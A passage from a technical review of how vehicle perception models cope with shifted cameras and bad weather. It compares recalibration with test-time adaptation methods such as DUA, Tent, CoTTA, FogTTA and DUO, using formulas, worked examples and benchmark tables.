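| The same, with true depths substituted | 34.8 | 70.0 | 39.0 |
| Trained at car height, with CHARM3R | 19.5 | 55.7 | 27.3 |
| Trained at the height of the test | 71.0 | 53.8 | 62.3 |

The bottom row shows that the images contain enough information at every height. The collapse in the top row therefore comes from what the network learned, and different weights could in principle repair it. (Nobody has explained why networks trained at the lowest height did better than those trained at car height. Kumar and colleagues leave the question open.)

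Depth was the largest source of error. GUP Net placed objects an average of 0.63 metres too near when the camera was higher and 0.53 metres too far when it was lower. Small depth errors can cause a large fall in the score because the overlap rule is strict. A box for a car 4.5 metres long fails the rule when it is misplaced by 0.8 metres along the car's length.

The errors make sense if the network judges depth partly by where an object appears in the image. On a flat road, nearer objects appear lower. Raising the camera moves objects down in the image, so they seem nearer.

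A detector can also calculate depth with the ground formula, using the camera's known height and the pixel where the object meets the road. A version that used only this formula erred in the opposite direction, placing objects 0.55 metres too far away with the higher camera and 0.80 metres too near with the lower one. CHARM3R averages the two estimates inside the network, which brought the average depth error below 0.1 metres. Its detection scores remained far below those of networks trained at the right height, because errors that cancel on average can still be large for individual objects.

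Kumar and colleagues also give a proof that the two estimates must err in opposite directions, but the half about the ground formula does not hold. If the camera is raised from 1.5 to 2.26 metres, a road point 50 metres away has a slope below the horizon of 2.26/50. Dividing the new height by that slope gives exactly 50 metres, with no error. The proof uses the new height but treats the change in slope as negligible, which would give 2.26/(1.5/50), or about 75 metres. Kumar and colleagues did measure opposite errors in these detectors, but the errors may not cancel in others.

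CHARM3R also requires the new camera height as input, so it is better suited to a new vehicle model than to drift. If the stored height were still 1.5 metres, the ground formula would give 33 metres instead of 50. Both estimates would then be too short, so averaging them would not cancel the errors.

### Recalibrating, tolerating or adapting

Online calibration re-estimates the six numbers while the vehicle is in use. The methods that Pan and colleagues review usually compare the camera with a lidar. The software projects the lidar points into the image using the stored extrinsics, and a network estimates from the misalignment how the camera has moved. The corrected numbers then replace the stored ones.

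This is useful for safety because engineers can interpret six numbers. They can set limits, reject an estimate in which a camera turns 5° between two frames, and send the car to a workshop if the pitch keeps drifting in one direction. However, most of these methods need a lidar or another sensor, and any remaining error directly affects detection. The lidar can shift too, and a mismatch between two sensors doesn't show which of them has moved.

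Tolerant models such as CAPE, NCGR and RECO need neither measurements nor updates on the road. They reduce the loss in performance but don't remove it. RECO comes closest to recalibration because it predicts corrections to all six pose parameters, but it predicts one set for the near part of the scene and another for the far part. A rigid camera has only one pose, so the two sets can't both describe it. A version with a single correction scored about 33 regardless of the yaw offset, which was worse than no correction except at an offset of 2. RECO apparently compensates for the effects of a shift without estimating the camera's actual pose. Tolerance can also hide a loosening mount, because the model keeps working reasonably well until the error exceeds the range it was trained on.

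Changing the network's weights is most useful when the network has learned habits tied to one camera or one position, as GUP Net had. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *IntriAdapt*, show how this can work for intrinsics. Their base model predicts a 3D position for every pixel of an image. Each predicted position implies a viewing direction from the camera, and the known intrinsics imply another. The loss, averaged over the pixels, measures the disagreement:

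loss = 1 − cos(angle between the predicted and the known direction)

The method freezes the original network and trains only an adapter, an added module with 1.57 million parameters, about 0.4% as many as the backbone has. Chen and colleagues trained one adapter per camera, using 20 updates on a single sequence, then applied it unchanged to other sequences from that camera. Across six datasets, including the driving recordings of KITTI, the average depth error was 12.5% with the adapter and 13.9% without it, when both models had the correct intrinsics. On KITTI, adaptation took 117 seconds on a data-centre processor and did not increase the processing time per frame afterwards.

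The intrinsics can supervise the network here because they are known and do not depend on the scene. But the loss compares directions within the camera's own coordinates. If the mount turns, the lens and the correct directions stay the same, so the loss would not reflect the change. A similar method for extrinsics would need a reference outside the camera, such as a lidar, a neighbouring camera or the vehicle's own motion. With such a reference, correcting the six extrinsic parameters is usually simpler than training the network to compensate for errors in them.

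Adapting the weights to a shifted camera would also cause errors after the camera is repaired. Suppose a network learns to place objects a little nearer because its camera has tipped down, and a workshop then straightens the camera. The calibration is now correct, but the network still compensates for the tilt and places everything too near. The workshop would have to restore the original weights as well.

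Recalibration is therefore the natural remedy for drift in a model that uses explicit projection, with some tolerance built in for jitter too brief to estimate. Weight adaptation makes more sense for a new, permanent mounting position, because engineers can do it before the vehicle goes on sale, with labelled data and proper tests.

### Why confidence can miss the error

Minimising entropy, as Tent does, works only if the shift makes the model less certain, and a slightly tilted camera may not do that. The pedestrian is as sharp as before, and the network might give the class "pedestrian" a probability of 0.95, with an entropy of about 0.2. The box may be 10 metres from the correct position, but class entropy does not measure position error. Because the loss is already low, the update changes little, and the changes it does make are not particularly likely to move the box back.

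Kumar and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Raising the camera cut GUP Net's score from 53.8 to 7.2 when the required overlap was 0.7, but only from 76.5 to 41.0 when it was 0.5. The network still detected many of the cars but placed them slightly off. The paper does not report the detector's confidence, so this is indirect evidence.

Larger errors, or errors that differ between cameras, can lower confidence, because a BEV model then combines image features that don't belong together. Even so, the cause is hard to find. One component of NCGR estimates each camera's error from its image features. In the nuScenes tests, however, the error exists only in the stored calibration values, so the images contain no trace of it. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate mostly reflects the range of errors in training. The features in the BEV map do contain signs of disagreement between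 neighbouring cameras, but these can point to the wrong camera. NCGR made corrections even for the front camera, the only one without an error.

Geometric checks are more promising than checks based on confidence. When the vehicle drives 10 metres toward a parked car, the car's estimated distance should fall by 10 metres, but in the earlier example it fell by 18.4 metres. Two cameras with overlapping views should place a cyclist at the same spot. The test of Fang and colleagues is also geometric. It compares the vehicle's planned position with its actual one, so it would detect a misplaced obstacle only if the obstacle had changed the planned path.

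### Shifted cameras in bad weather

None of these experiments combines a shifted camera with bad weather, although a car in winter can easily have both. The combined loss may not equal the sum of the two separate losses. Dense fog hides distant objects, which a pitch error misplaces most, so the tilt might do less additional harm in fog. But snow and fog also degrade the lidar returns and image detail that online calibration depends on, so a shift could go uncorrected for longer.

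TTA could make the combination of fog and a tipped camera worse. Fog lowers the model's confidence, which gives TTA something to correct, and the model may get better at recognising cars in fog. But if the camera has also tipped, the model will put those cars in the wrong places. A method that trains on the model's own boxes would then treat the wrong positions as correct, and the higher confidence after the update would look like success.

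SHIFT already varies the weather in the CARLA simulator, and Kumar and colleagues moved the camera in the same simulator, so a proper test is possible. Running the same drives in clear weather, in fog, with a tilted camera, and with both would show whether the accuracy losses from fog and tilt add together, and whether a method that recovers accuracy in fog still does so when the camera has moved.

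## How a model can learn from images without labels

Without labels, a vehicle can't measure its own perception errors. Every test-time adaptation (TTA) method therefore adjusts the model to improve a quantity it can measure that usually improves along with accuracy, such as the model's confidence or its agreement with a second network. This works only while improving that quantity also improves accuracy, which can stop being true in fog or when the camera is tipped.

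### Recomputed normalisation statistics

The simplest method needs no loss at all. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each internal feature so that later layers receive values in a familiar range:

output = scale × (feature − mean) / standard deviation + shift

The mean and standard deviation used for normalisation come from the training images and normally stay fixed after release. Suppose a feature that responds to edges has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 in clear weather, and a pedestrian's outline produces a value of 14. Before the scale and shift, this normalises to 1. Fog that cuts contrast to 40% reduces the 14 to 5.6, which normalises to −1.1 with the stored statistics, so later layers receive a value that would normally indicate an unusually weak edge. Across the foggy images, however, the feature has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation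 of 1.6, and normalising 5.6 with these statistics gives 1 again.

Mirza, Micorek and colleagues, in *The Norm Must Go On*, built a method called DUA on this idea. DUA makes a small batch from each incoming frame by flipping, cropping and rotating it, computes the batch's mean, and mixes it into the stored one:

new mean = (1 − w) × old mean + w × batch mean, with w = 0.1 × 0.94^k + 0.005 for frame k

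The variance follows the same rule, and the learned weights do not change. The weight w starts at about 10% and falls below 1% after about 50 frames, so early frames change the statistics much more than later ones do.

The team tested DUA on YOLOv3, an older 2D detector trained on clear KITTI images. In artificial fog with 30 metres of visibility, average precision rose from 30.9 to 51.4 for cars and from 34.1 to 48.5 for pedestrians. Training on labelled foggy images gave 71.3 and 64.5, so updating the statistics alone produced about half the improvement that labelled training did. In artificial rain, average precision for pedestrians rose from 66.7 to 70.3, compared with 76.1 for training with labels.

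Another test alternated between clear and foggy images. mAP on the clear images was originally 90.7. When they first returned after fog, it was 84.9 and recovered to 89.3. The second time, it was 80.1 and recovered only to 86.7. Mirza and colleagues call the drop minor, but it grew from 5.8 points at the first return to 10.6 at the second.

DUA assumes that changes in the features' statistics come from the weather, not from the content of the scene. When a car leaves a city for an empty motorway, the images contain fewer edges because there are fewer objects, and DUA would amplify the remaining edges as if fog had weakened them.

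Changes in network design have also made DUA less useful. Many current perception models are transformers, which mostly use layer normalisation. Layer normalisation computes its statistics from each input, so there are no stored statistics to correct. When Wang, Fink and colleagues recomputed the batch normalisation statistics in SegFormer, a segmentation transformer with only one batch normalisation layer, its mIoU on ACDC fell from 56.7 to 52.0.

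DUA needs no gradients, and Mirza and colleagues describe the computation it adds as negligible, though they don't report the time per frame. By default, it passes 64 altered copies of each frame through the network. On small photographs, eight copies worked almost as well.

### Entropy minimisation

Tent uses the same batch normalisation layers and adds a loss, the entropy of the model's predictions:

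H = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c), summed over the classes c

Tent's loss is the entropy of the model's predictions, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The case for this loss is a correlation that Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues observed on CIFAR-100-C, a set of small, artificially damaged photographs. Predictions with lower entropy were more often correct, and heavier damage raised both the entropy and the supervised loss. Tent works only if lowering the entropy also lowers the error.

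A single prediction shows how it can fail. Suppose a pedestrian is standing in the fog, and the model gives "no pedestrian" a probability of 0.6 and "pedestrian" 0.4. The entropy is

−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) = 0.67 nats

If an image contains a pedestrian and an update raises the probability of "no pedestrian" from 0.6 to 0.9, the entropy loss halves from 0.67 to 0.33 nats, even though the prediction has got worse. A loss that used the true label, −ln of the probability for "pedestrian", would have risen from 0.92 to 2.30.

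Raising "pedestrian" to 0.9 would also lower the entropy to 0.33, but the prediction would first have to pass through 0.5, where the entropy peaks at 0.69. Gradient descent only moves towards lower entropy, so Tent, applied to this prediction alone, raises the probability of whichever answer the model already rates as more likely.

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues acknowledge this problem with single predictions, so they optimise whole batches, in which all predictions depend on the same few parameters. If the batch contains many pedestrians whom the model recognises fairly well, a change that makes those predictions more certain may also lift the doubtful one above 0.5. But if most of the doubtful predictions for pedestrians are below 0.5, updating the shared parameters can push all of them lower.

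Much of Tent's improvement comes from recomputing the statistics. On CIFAR-10-C, a similar dataset with ten classes, the error was 40.8% without adaptation, 17.3% with recomputed statistics alone, and 14.3% with Tent. The entropy step therefore contributed 3 of the 26.5 percentage points by which Tent reduced the error.

Tent did badly in a longer test on real driving images. Wang, Fink and colleagues ran SegFormer through 400 ACDC images each of fog, night, rain and snow, and repeated the sequence ten times. Tent averaged 52.3 mIoU, compared with 56.7 for the unadapted network. The two were level in the first round, but Tent then declined through error accumulation, the growth of mistakes when a model learns from its own wrong predictions. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Tent, which was designed for networks with batch normalisation.

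Later methods mostly keep the entropy loss and restrict where it applies. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes EATA, which learns only from predictions with entropy below a set threshold, and SAR, which looks for parameters that can change slightly without changing the entropy much. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) explains that EATA filters out high-entropy samples because learning from them can make the model worse.

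EATA would probably skip the pedestrian in the example, because the entropy of 0.67 is close to the maximum for two classes. That avoids the harm but doesn't help the model detect the pedestrian. A mistake is more likely to pass the filter if the model gives the wrong class a probability of 0.9, and the update would then reinforce it.

### Pseudo-labels from an averaged teacher

A pseudo-label is a model's own prediction used as if it were the correct answer. If a model trains directly on its own probabilities, the loss is simply the entropy again. Many methods therefore take the pseudo-labels from a second network, the teacher, and train a student to match it:

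loss = −Σ teacher(c) × ln student(c)

CoTTA, the method of Wang, Fink and colleagues, uses an EMA teacher, whose weights are an exponential moving average of the student's past weights:

new teacher = α × old teacher + (1 − α) × student

With α close to 1, a single bad student update hardly changes the teacher. But averaging over time can't correct an error the source model already makes, because teacher and student both start as copies of that model. At first, the teacher also gives "no pedestrian" a probability of 0.6.

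If the source model's confidence is low, CoTTA averages the teacher's predictions for several rescaled and mirrored versions of the frame. Suppose the teacher gives "no pedestrian" a probability of 0.60 at normal size but 0.45 and 0.30 in two enlarged versions, where the pedestrian is easier to recognise. The average is 0.45, so the pseudo-label now favours "pedestrian" and trains the student towards the correct answer. This requires the errors to differ between versions. If the fog has hidden the pedestrian completely, enlarging the image doesn't help. When the source model's confidence is high, CoTTA uses the teacher's prediction for the unaltered frame, because the team found that random alterations sometimes made good predictions worse.

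CoTTA updates all of the network's weights. To limit how far they drift, it gives each of the student's weights a 1% chance of being reset to its source-model value after every update. After 69 updates, about half of the weights will have been reset at least once.

Each of CoTTA's three parts lowered the error on CIFAR-10-C. Tent running continually had an error of 20.7%. The error was 18.3% with the EMA teacher, 17.4% after adding averaging over altered images, and 16.2% after also adding restoration. Over the ten rounds on ACDC, CoTTA averaged an mIoU of 58.6, 1.9 points higher than with no adaptation.

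| Condition in ACDC | SegFormer, unadapted | CoTTA, round 1 | CoTTA, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 69.1 | 70.9 | 70.8 |
| Night | 40.3 | 41.2 | 41.0 |
| Rain | 59.7 | 62.4 | 62.8 |
| Snow | 57.8 | 59.7 | 59.7 |

CoTTA's main achievement is its stability. But its gain was smallest at night, where the unadapted network was weakest, and nine more passes over the same images improved the results very little.

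Wang, Fink and colleagues don't report the time per frame, but their method must require a lot of computation. For ACDC, they used seven image sizes with mirroring. If the teacher processes the original and mirrored images at every size, it makes 14 passes and processes about 25 times as many pixels as in one ordinary pass, before the student starts training.

*FogTTA*, the 2026 method that slightly improved the detector RF-DETR in artificial fog, keeps the EMA teacher but avoids most of this computation. The vehicle uses the teacher as its detector while the student trains beside it. For every frame, the teacher detects objects in two lightly altered versions of the image. The method merges the results, discards boxes with a confidence below 0.3, and removes near-duplicates. The student receives a heavily altered version, with changed colours, blur and blanked-out patches, and learns to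 reproduce the teacher's boxes. Each of the teacher's weights then moves 0.1% of the way towards the student's.

Bad student updates therefore reach the vehicle only in very small steps, but so do good ones. If the student changes and then stays fixed, the teacher needs 693 updates to move halfway towards it, which takes over a minute at ten updates per second.

The low threshold has an interesting effect on the pedestrian example. A detection with a confidence of 0.4 passes it and becomes a pseudo-label, so the student learns to find the pedestrian, whereas entropy minimisation would have pushed the pedestrian's probability down. A signpost that the teacher takes for a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.4 becomes a pseudo-label too. To limit the damage, Abedi and colleagues use the varifocal loss:

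loss = −Σ α × [q × (1 − p)^γ × ln p + (1 − q) × p^γ × ln(1 − p)]

Here p is the student's confidence, q is the overlap between the student's box and the teacher's, and α and γ are constants that balance the terms. A high q raises the confidence and a low q lowers it. But q measures agreement between two networks that began as copies of each other. If both put the same box around the signpost, q is high.

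Removing both safeguards, the filter and the varifocal loss, cut the gain in mAP from 1.5 points to 0.2. For riders, the full method closed 3.1 points of the 3.9-point gap to a detector trained on labelled fog images, but it closed only 1.1 of 4.4 points for pedestrians and 1.0 of 7.0 for cars.

Abedi and colleagues also compare FogTTA with three earlier TTA detectors, which scored between 28.7 and 33.7. Since RF-DETR scored 56.1 without any adaptation, most of FogTTA's advantage comes from the detector. The team measured the final score on separate images after a full pass through the foggy training set, so it doesn't show how the detector performs during its first minutes in fog. They call the method real-time but report no time per frame.

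In *Fully Test-Time Adaptation for Object Detection*, Ruan and Tang (2024) choose pseudo-labels using confidence and two indicators based on how much boxes overlap. They report substantial gains on five datasets.

### Uncertainty about class and distance

A monocular 3D detector has to estimate an object's distance as well as its class from a single image. Lin, Zhang and colleagues found in *MonoTTA* that bad weather sharply lowers the scores such a detector gives to objects. One detector, MonoFlex, had an mAP of 46.2 on clear KITTI images and 7.2 in artificial fog, where many objects scored below 0.2, the threshold for reporting a detection. In a second detector, MonoGround, detections that still scored highly remained fairly reliable.

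MonoTTA therefore learns mainly from high-scoring objects. It sets the bar with a moving average:

new threshold = β × (mean score of the detections in this batch) + (1 − β) × old threshold

One part of the loss raises the model's confidence in objects that score above the threshold. Lin and colleagues found that this also raised the scores of weaker detections. The other part applies what they call negative learning to low-scoring objects, which lowers the score of a randomly chosen class other than the most likely one. If an object scores 0.10 for car, 0.12 for pedestrian and 0.03 for cyclist, the update might lower the cyclist score, which leaves open whether the object is a car or a pedestrian. It could equally lower the car score, which would be an error if the object is a car.

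Neither part directly concerns distance. Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) added a signal for distance in their method DUO, described in *Adaptive Dual Uncertainty Optimization*. MonoFlex makes several estimates of an object's depth, one directly and the others from the geometry of points on the object. It also predicts the uncertainty of each estimate and gives more weight to the more certain ones. The team found that minimising these uncertainties, as Tent does with entropy, makes the system collapse. The direct estimate has no geometry to constrain it, so its uncertainty falls fastest and it gets most of the weight.

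Suppose the two geometric estimates put a car at 30 and 31 metres and the direct one puts it at 40, each with an uncertainty of 2 metres. If the weights are inversely proportional to uncertainty, the average is 33.7 metres. If an update then cuts the direct estimate's uncertainty to 0.1 metres, the average rises to 39.1 metres. As in the pedestrian example, the model has become more certain without any new evidence.

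DUO instead assumes that the surfaces of objects are mostly smooth. From the predicted depths, it calculates N, the direction that the surface faces at each pixel, and penalises abrupt changes between neighbours:

penalty = |2N(u, v) − N(u + 1, v) − N(u − 1, v)|² + the same term in the vertical direction

The penalty counts less at visible edges in the image, where depth may really jump, and applies only inside boxes whose class is fairly certain. It can smooth a ragged depth map, but it doesn't measure whether the object is in the right place. Adding five metres to every depth leaves all the surface directions unchanged, so there would be no penalty if a tipped camera made the whole car appear farther away by the same amount.

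For the class, DUO adapts the focal loss, a common training loss that gives uncertain predictions more weight. The original needs the correct label. Hu and colleagues replace that label with an estimate y₀ derived from the predicted probabilities:

loss = −α × (1 − p)^γ × y₀ × ln p

y₀ ≈ (I + γ(1 − ln p) × ppᵀ − γ ln p × diag(p))⁻¹ p

In these formulas, p is the list of class probabilities, I is the identity matrix and diag(p) is a matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal. The change gives objects with uncertain predictions more influence than plain entropy does. But y₀ depends only on the predicted probabilities, so the loss is still the same for a correct prediction and a wrong one with the same probabilities.

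Hu and colleagues compared these methods on MonoFlex. The KITTI columns give average precision for cars, out of 100, under artificial corruptions at the highest severity. The nuScenes columns give results on real recordings, where the detector was trained by day and tested at night, or trained in sun and tested in rain. DeYO is an entropy method that also checks how predictions change when the image is altered. The last column gives the processing time, including detection, on a powerful desktop graphics card.

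| Method | KITTI, 13 corruptions | KITTI, fog | KITTI, snow | nuScenes, night | nuScenes, rain | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 4.5 | 7.7 | 5.1 | 1.5 | 6.9 | 26 ms |
| Tent | 19.7 | 35.4 | 23.9 | 3.3 | 8.5 | 31 ms |
| EATA | 20.0 | 35.7 | 24.8 | – | – | 29 ms |
| DeYO | 20.3 | 35.2 | 24.9 | 4.7 | 9.3 | 87 ms |
| MonoTTA | 20.9 | 36.4 | 25.9 | 6.9 | 9.5 | 33 ms |
| DUO | 23.0 | 38.4 | 29.1 | 9.1 | 11.5 | 32 ms |

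On the artificial corruptions, Tent accounts for 15 of the 18 points that DUO gained. Much of that gain probably came from the new statistics, as it did on small photographs, but the table doesn't show their effect separately. DUO scored 21.0 with its class loss alone, about the same as MonoTTA, so its advantage over MonoTTA comes from adding the smoothness penalty.

The later methods have a clearer advantage on the real recordings. At night, DUO scored 9 out of 100, almost three times as high as Tent, but this is far too low to rely on for driving. Pedestrians also remained hard to detect. Their average score over the 13 corruptions rose from 0.9 to 6.3 with Tent and to 7.2 with DUO.

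With milder corruptions, adaptation made less difference and sometimes lowered the score. At the lowest severity, the average score for cars was 25.9 without adaptation, 38.3 with Tent and 39.7 with DUO. When the only change was a slight increase in brightness, the unadapted MonoFlex scored 45.3, while all five adaptation methods scored between 44.4 and 44.9.

*Self-Bootstrapping for Versatile Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) pursues the same goal with a different loss, which also trains the parts of the detector that output position, size, depth and angle. It reports gains over MonoTTA of 1.4 points for cars and 2.4 points for pedestrians across 13 corruptions. DUO gained only 0.5 points over MonoTTA for pedestrians on MonoFlex, but Hu and colleagues did not test the two newer methods against each other.

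DUO adds only 6 milliseconds per image, but the KITTI tests processed images in batches of 16. A single camera recording ten frames per second takes 1.6 seconds to fill such a batch, and a car can't wait that long for its detections. The car would have to use smaller batches or update the model less often than it detects objects.

### Consistency over time and with the vehicle's motion

All the signals so far come from the model's own outputs or internal features. The vehicle also knows roughly how far it has moved, from its wheel sensors for example, and it can use this to check positions. Suppose the model places a parked car at position x in vehicle coordinates, and the vehicle then moves by d and turns by a rotation R. A consistency loss compares the next prediction with the position that this motion implies:

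loss = |next predicted position − R × (x − d)|²

This signal is well suited to camera tilt. In the earlier example of a camera tipped down by half a degree, a parked car seemed to come 18.4 metres closer while the vehicle drove 10 metres, a discrepancy of 8.4 metres.

Other errors produce little or no discrepancy. If the camera has sunk by 10 centimetres, every distance comes out 7% too long, and the same 10-metre drive produces a discrepancy of only 0.7 metres. An error that adds exactly five metres to every distance produces none, because the estimate still falls by the correct 10 metres, from 55 to 45.

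Moving objects are harder to use. A cyclist at 18 km/h covers 2.5 metres in half a second, which the formula would count as an error. The method could use only stationary objects, but it would then depend on the model to identify them. If it instead allows for each object's predicted velocity, the model can lower the loss by predicting that a parked car whose position it got wrong is driving towards the vehicle.

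Detections can be consistent across frames and still be wrong about whether an object exists. If the model detects a pedestrian in one frame and misses them in the next, an update can make the detections consistent by training the model to detect the pedestrian in both frames or in neither.

Abedi and colleagues suggest using information over time as a next step for FogTTA. Fang and colleagues already use the vehicle's own motion, but only for the planned path.

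## How updates on unlabelled data go wrong, and how that can be detected

Test-time adaptation (TTA) can leave a perception model worse than the source model. The loss often keeps falling while this happens, so it is not a reliable way to detect the problem.

### Error accumulation and periodic resets

Errors that a model reinforces by learning from its own predictions can build up so slowly that a short test misses them.

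Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, therefore built streams of 7.5 million images each, equivalent to about 208 hours of recording at ten frames per second. The images are everyday photographs with two artificial corruptions at a time, one fading in while the other fades out. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on streams at three difficulty levels.

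| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Recomputed statistics only | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| EATA | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Recomputing the statistics for each batch carries nothing forward, so errors can't accumulate. Tent also recomputes them but adds the entropy step, which turned a gain of 8.5 points on the easy stream into a loss of 30. CoTTA was stable over ten rounds of ACDC but fell below the unadapted network here. Those ten rounds contain only 16,000 images, less than half an hour of driving at ten frames per second. EATA did well with ResNet-50, but with a vision transformer it scored 38.5 on the medium stream, compared with 42.0 without adaptation.

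Press and colleagues propose RDumb as a remedy. It adapts with a form of entropy minimisation, but discards all changes and returns to the source model every 1,000 updates of 64 images each. Resetting loses little accuracy because, in their tests, accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images and then declined more slowly than it had risen. The exact interval hardly mattered on a separate set of corruptions, where accuracy was 46.0% with a reset every 500 updates, 46.7% with every 1,000 and 46.4% with every 2,000. Resetting doesn't guarantee an improvement over the source model, though. With a Swin transformer, a newer network design, RDumb scored 8.0 on the hard stream, compared with 9.3 without adaptation.

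*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) objects that accuracy drops sharply after each reset and that a single interval is unlikely to suit every case. For one camera at ten frames per second, RDumb's interval lasts an hour and 47 minutes. If a reset came on a foggy motorway, distant cars that the adapted model had been detecting could disappear from the output from one frame to the next. Resetting only when the vehicle is parked would avoid this, but errors would have more time to build up on a long drive. Unlike methods that only slow the drift, however, resets return the vehicle to a model that the manufacturer has tested.

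A reset can also be triggered by signs of drift. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets the model when its entropy drifts or when KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, indicates drift. The paper reports accuracy 2 to 3 points higher than RDumb's on the medium streams, in runs of one million images. Entropy is an unreliable trigger for camera-pose drift because a slightly tilted camera may leave it unchanged.

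### Updating only where the sensor has evidence

Resets limit how long errors can build up. Each update can also give doubtful predictions less influence. *No Adaptation Without Observation* (Jiang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) does this for lidar segmentation by weighting each prediction according to how much evidence the sensor has at that location.

Their method projects each scan onto a grid as seen from the sensor. In every occupied cell, it counts the returns h whose distance is close to the cell's own distance d, and calculates

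support = ln h − 0.5 × ln d

Four matching returns at 10 metres give a support of 0.2, and a single return at 40 metres gives −1.8. The method rescales these values within the scan, converts them to scores between 0 and 1, and multiplies each by a second score based on the number of neighbouring cells that also contain returns. The product determines how much each cell contributes to the loss and scales the corrections that small added modules make to its features. The original network stays frozen.

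The tests used a network trained on one lidar dataset and run on another. From SemanticKITTI to nuScenes, mIoU was 32.0 without adaptation, 30.6 with Tent and 35.1 with the new method. In the opposite direction, the scores were 37.4, 38.1 and 46.7. Weighting by evidence may not explain most of this gain, because adding the weights raised mIoU by only 0.3 to 0.4 points in a separate comparison within each dataset. The added modules were also trained with labels before adaptation began, which may account for some of the improvement.

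Jiang and colleagues report clear improvements for classes with few lidar points, including cyclists. In their SemanticKITTI results, the method raises the pedestrian score from 78.1 to 79.4, but the cyclist score is 79.2 with and without it.

The method was not tested in bad weather, where its scoring has a weakness. The rescaling subtracts the scan's median, so the median cell always gets 0.5 for its own returns, however poor the scan is. The score for neighbouring cells can reduce this by at most a third. In dense fog, the method would therefore still learn from a scan with hardly any reliable evidence. Requiring a fixed minimum amount of evidence would be safer.

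A camera version would need a comparable measure, such as the share of an object's light that gets through the fog at each distance. Sakaridis and colleagues found the network's own confidence to be a poor substitute when they compared it with the annotators' record of unidentifiable pixels.

### Forgetting, and restoration when conditions change

In catastrophic forgetting, a model loses earlier competence as it adapts to new data. For example, after adapting to an hour of fog, a model may perform worse in sunshine than the source model.

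A network can forget even when it is trained on correct labels, so better pseudo-labels alone would not prevent forgetting. Kalb and Beyerer (2023), in *Principles of Forgetting in Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation in Adverse Weather Conditions*, trained the segmentation network DeepLabv3+ on Cityscapes and then continued training it on labelled ACDC images of a single condition. Its mIoU on Cityscapes fell from 72.0 to 44.0 after training on fog, 42.2 after snow, 38.8 after rain and 45.9 after night. This was ordinary training with 150 passes over the data, so a few minutes of TTA would presumably do less damage.

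Kalb and Beyerer used layer stitching to find where in the network the damage occurs. They passed a Cityscapes image through the first n layers of the retrained network and fed the result into layer n + 1 of the original network. If the combined network still segments the image well, the retrained layers produce features that the original network's later layers can use. Repeating this for each n shows where the two networks diverge.

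The score dropped sharply at the first layers, especially for networks retrained on fog or snow, and partly recovered a little deeper. The main cause was a change in simple features such as colour and fine texture, which also disrupted the stored statistics of the following normalisation layer. Tent and DUA change normalisation layers throughout the network, including the early ones, so they act directly on the most sensitive layers.

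Combining pre-training, altered colours in the training images and different normalisation layers reduced forgetting by about 20 points. Engineers have to make these changes before release. They could also store separate normalisation statistics for each condition, but the vehicle then has to detect which condition it is in.

Niloy, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Restoration of Source Knowledge in Continual Test Time Adaptation*, restore the source model whenever they detect a change in conditions. They trained a DeepLabv3+ network on Cityscapes and ran it on ACDC's fog, rain, snow and night images, ten times in a row. The table gives the average mIoU.

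| Method | Never reset | Reset at every announced change ("online") | Reset at every detected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 14.7 | 17.1 | 17.0 |
| DUA | 20.5 | 20.8 | 20.7 |

The name "online" is misleading because all three versions adapt while the images arrive. In the online version, the method receives an outside signal whenever conditions change and then restores the source model. Niloy and colleagues treat this as the best case, because a car has no such signal. Their automatic detector recovered nearly all of the difference.

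The comparison has no score for the unadapted network, so it can't show whether adaptation helped. Kalb and Beyerer's DeepLabv3+, which had a larger image encoder, averaged about 24 over the same four conditions before any retraining. Tent may therefore have been worse than no adaptation, even with perfectly timed resets, but the two networks differ too much for a firm conclusion.

The detector runs a second, unchanged copy of the source model and tracks the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its features. For each new batch, it calculates the KL divergence from the running values:

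divergence = ln(σ_new / σ_old) + (σ_old² + (μ_old − μ_new)²) / (2σ_new²) − 1/2

In the earlier example, an edge feature had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 in clear weather, and a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.6 in fog. This change gives a divergence of 8.7. If only the mean had changed, from 10 to 9, the divergence would be 0.03. The method averages the divergence over many features and restores the source model if the average rises more than 15 standard deviations above its recent level.

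On a sequence of 15 corruptions applied to small photographs, Tent's error rose from 37.5% on the first corruption to 96.9% on the last. It averaged 68.4% over the sequence, compared with 31.6% when the detector triggered resets and 31.3% when changes of corruption were announced.

Niloy and colleagues acknowledge that the detector works less well when two conditions look alike, but argue that missing such a change does less harm. Results for the mildest corruptions support this: Tent had an error of only 26.7% without resets, compared with 24.4% with announced resets. The argument is less convincing for gradual changes. At dusk, each batch differs only slightly from the running average, which keeps adjusting, so the divergence might never peak even though the car goes from day to night.

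Restoration also discards useful changes, so a car that drives into a second bank of fog has to adapt again. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) addresses recurring conditions with PeTTA, a method that adjusts the balance between adapting and preventing collapse. PeTTA had lower error than periodic resets on four image-classification datasets, at every reset interval tested.

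### Collapse onto frequent classes

A model can reduce its entropy to zero by assigning every pixel to the same class with complete certainty. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, deliberately caused this kind of collapse by running Tent with a very high learning rate on slightly noisy photographs. After a few updates, the network gave every image the same label.

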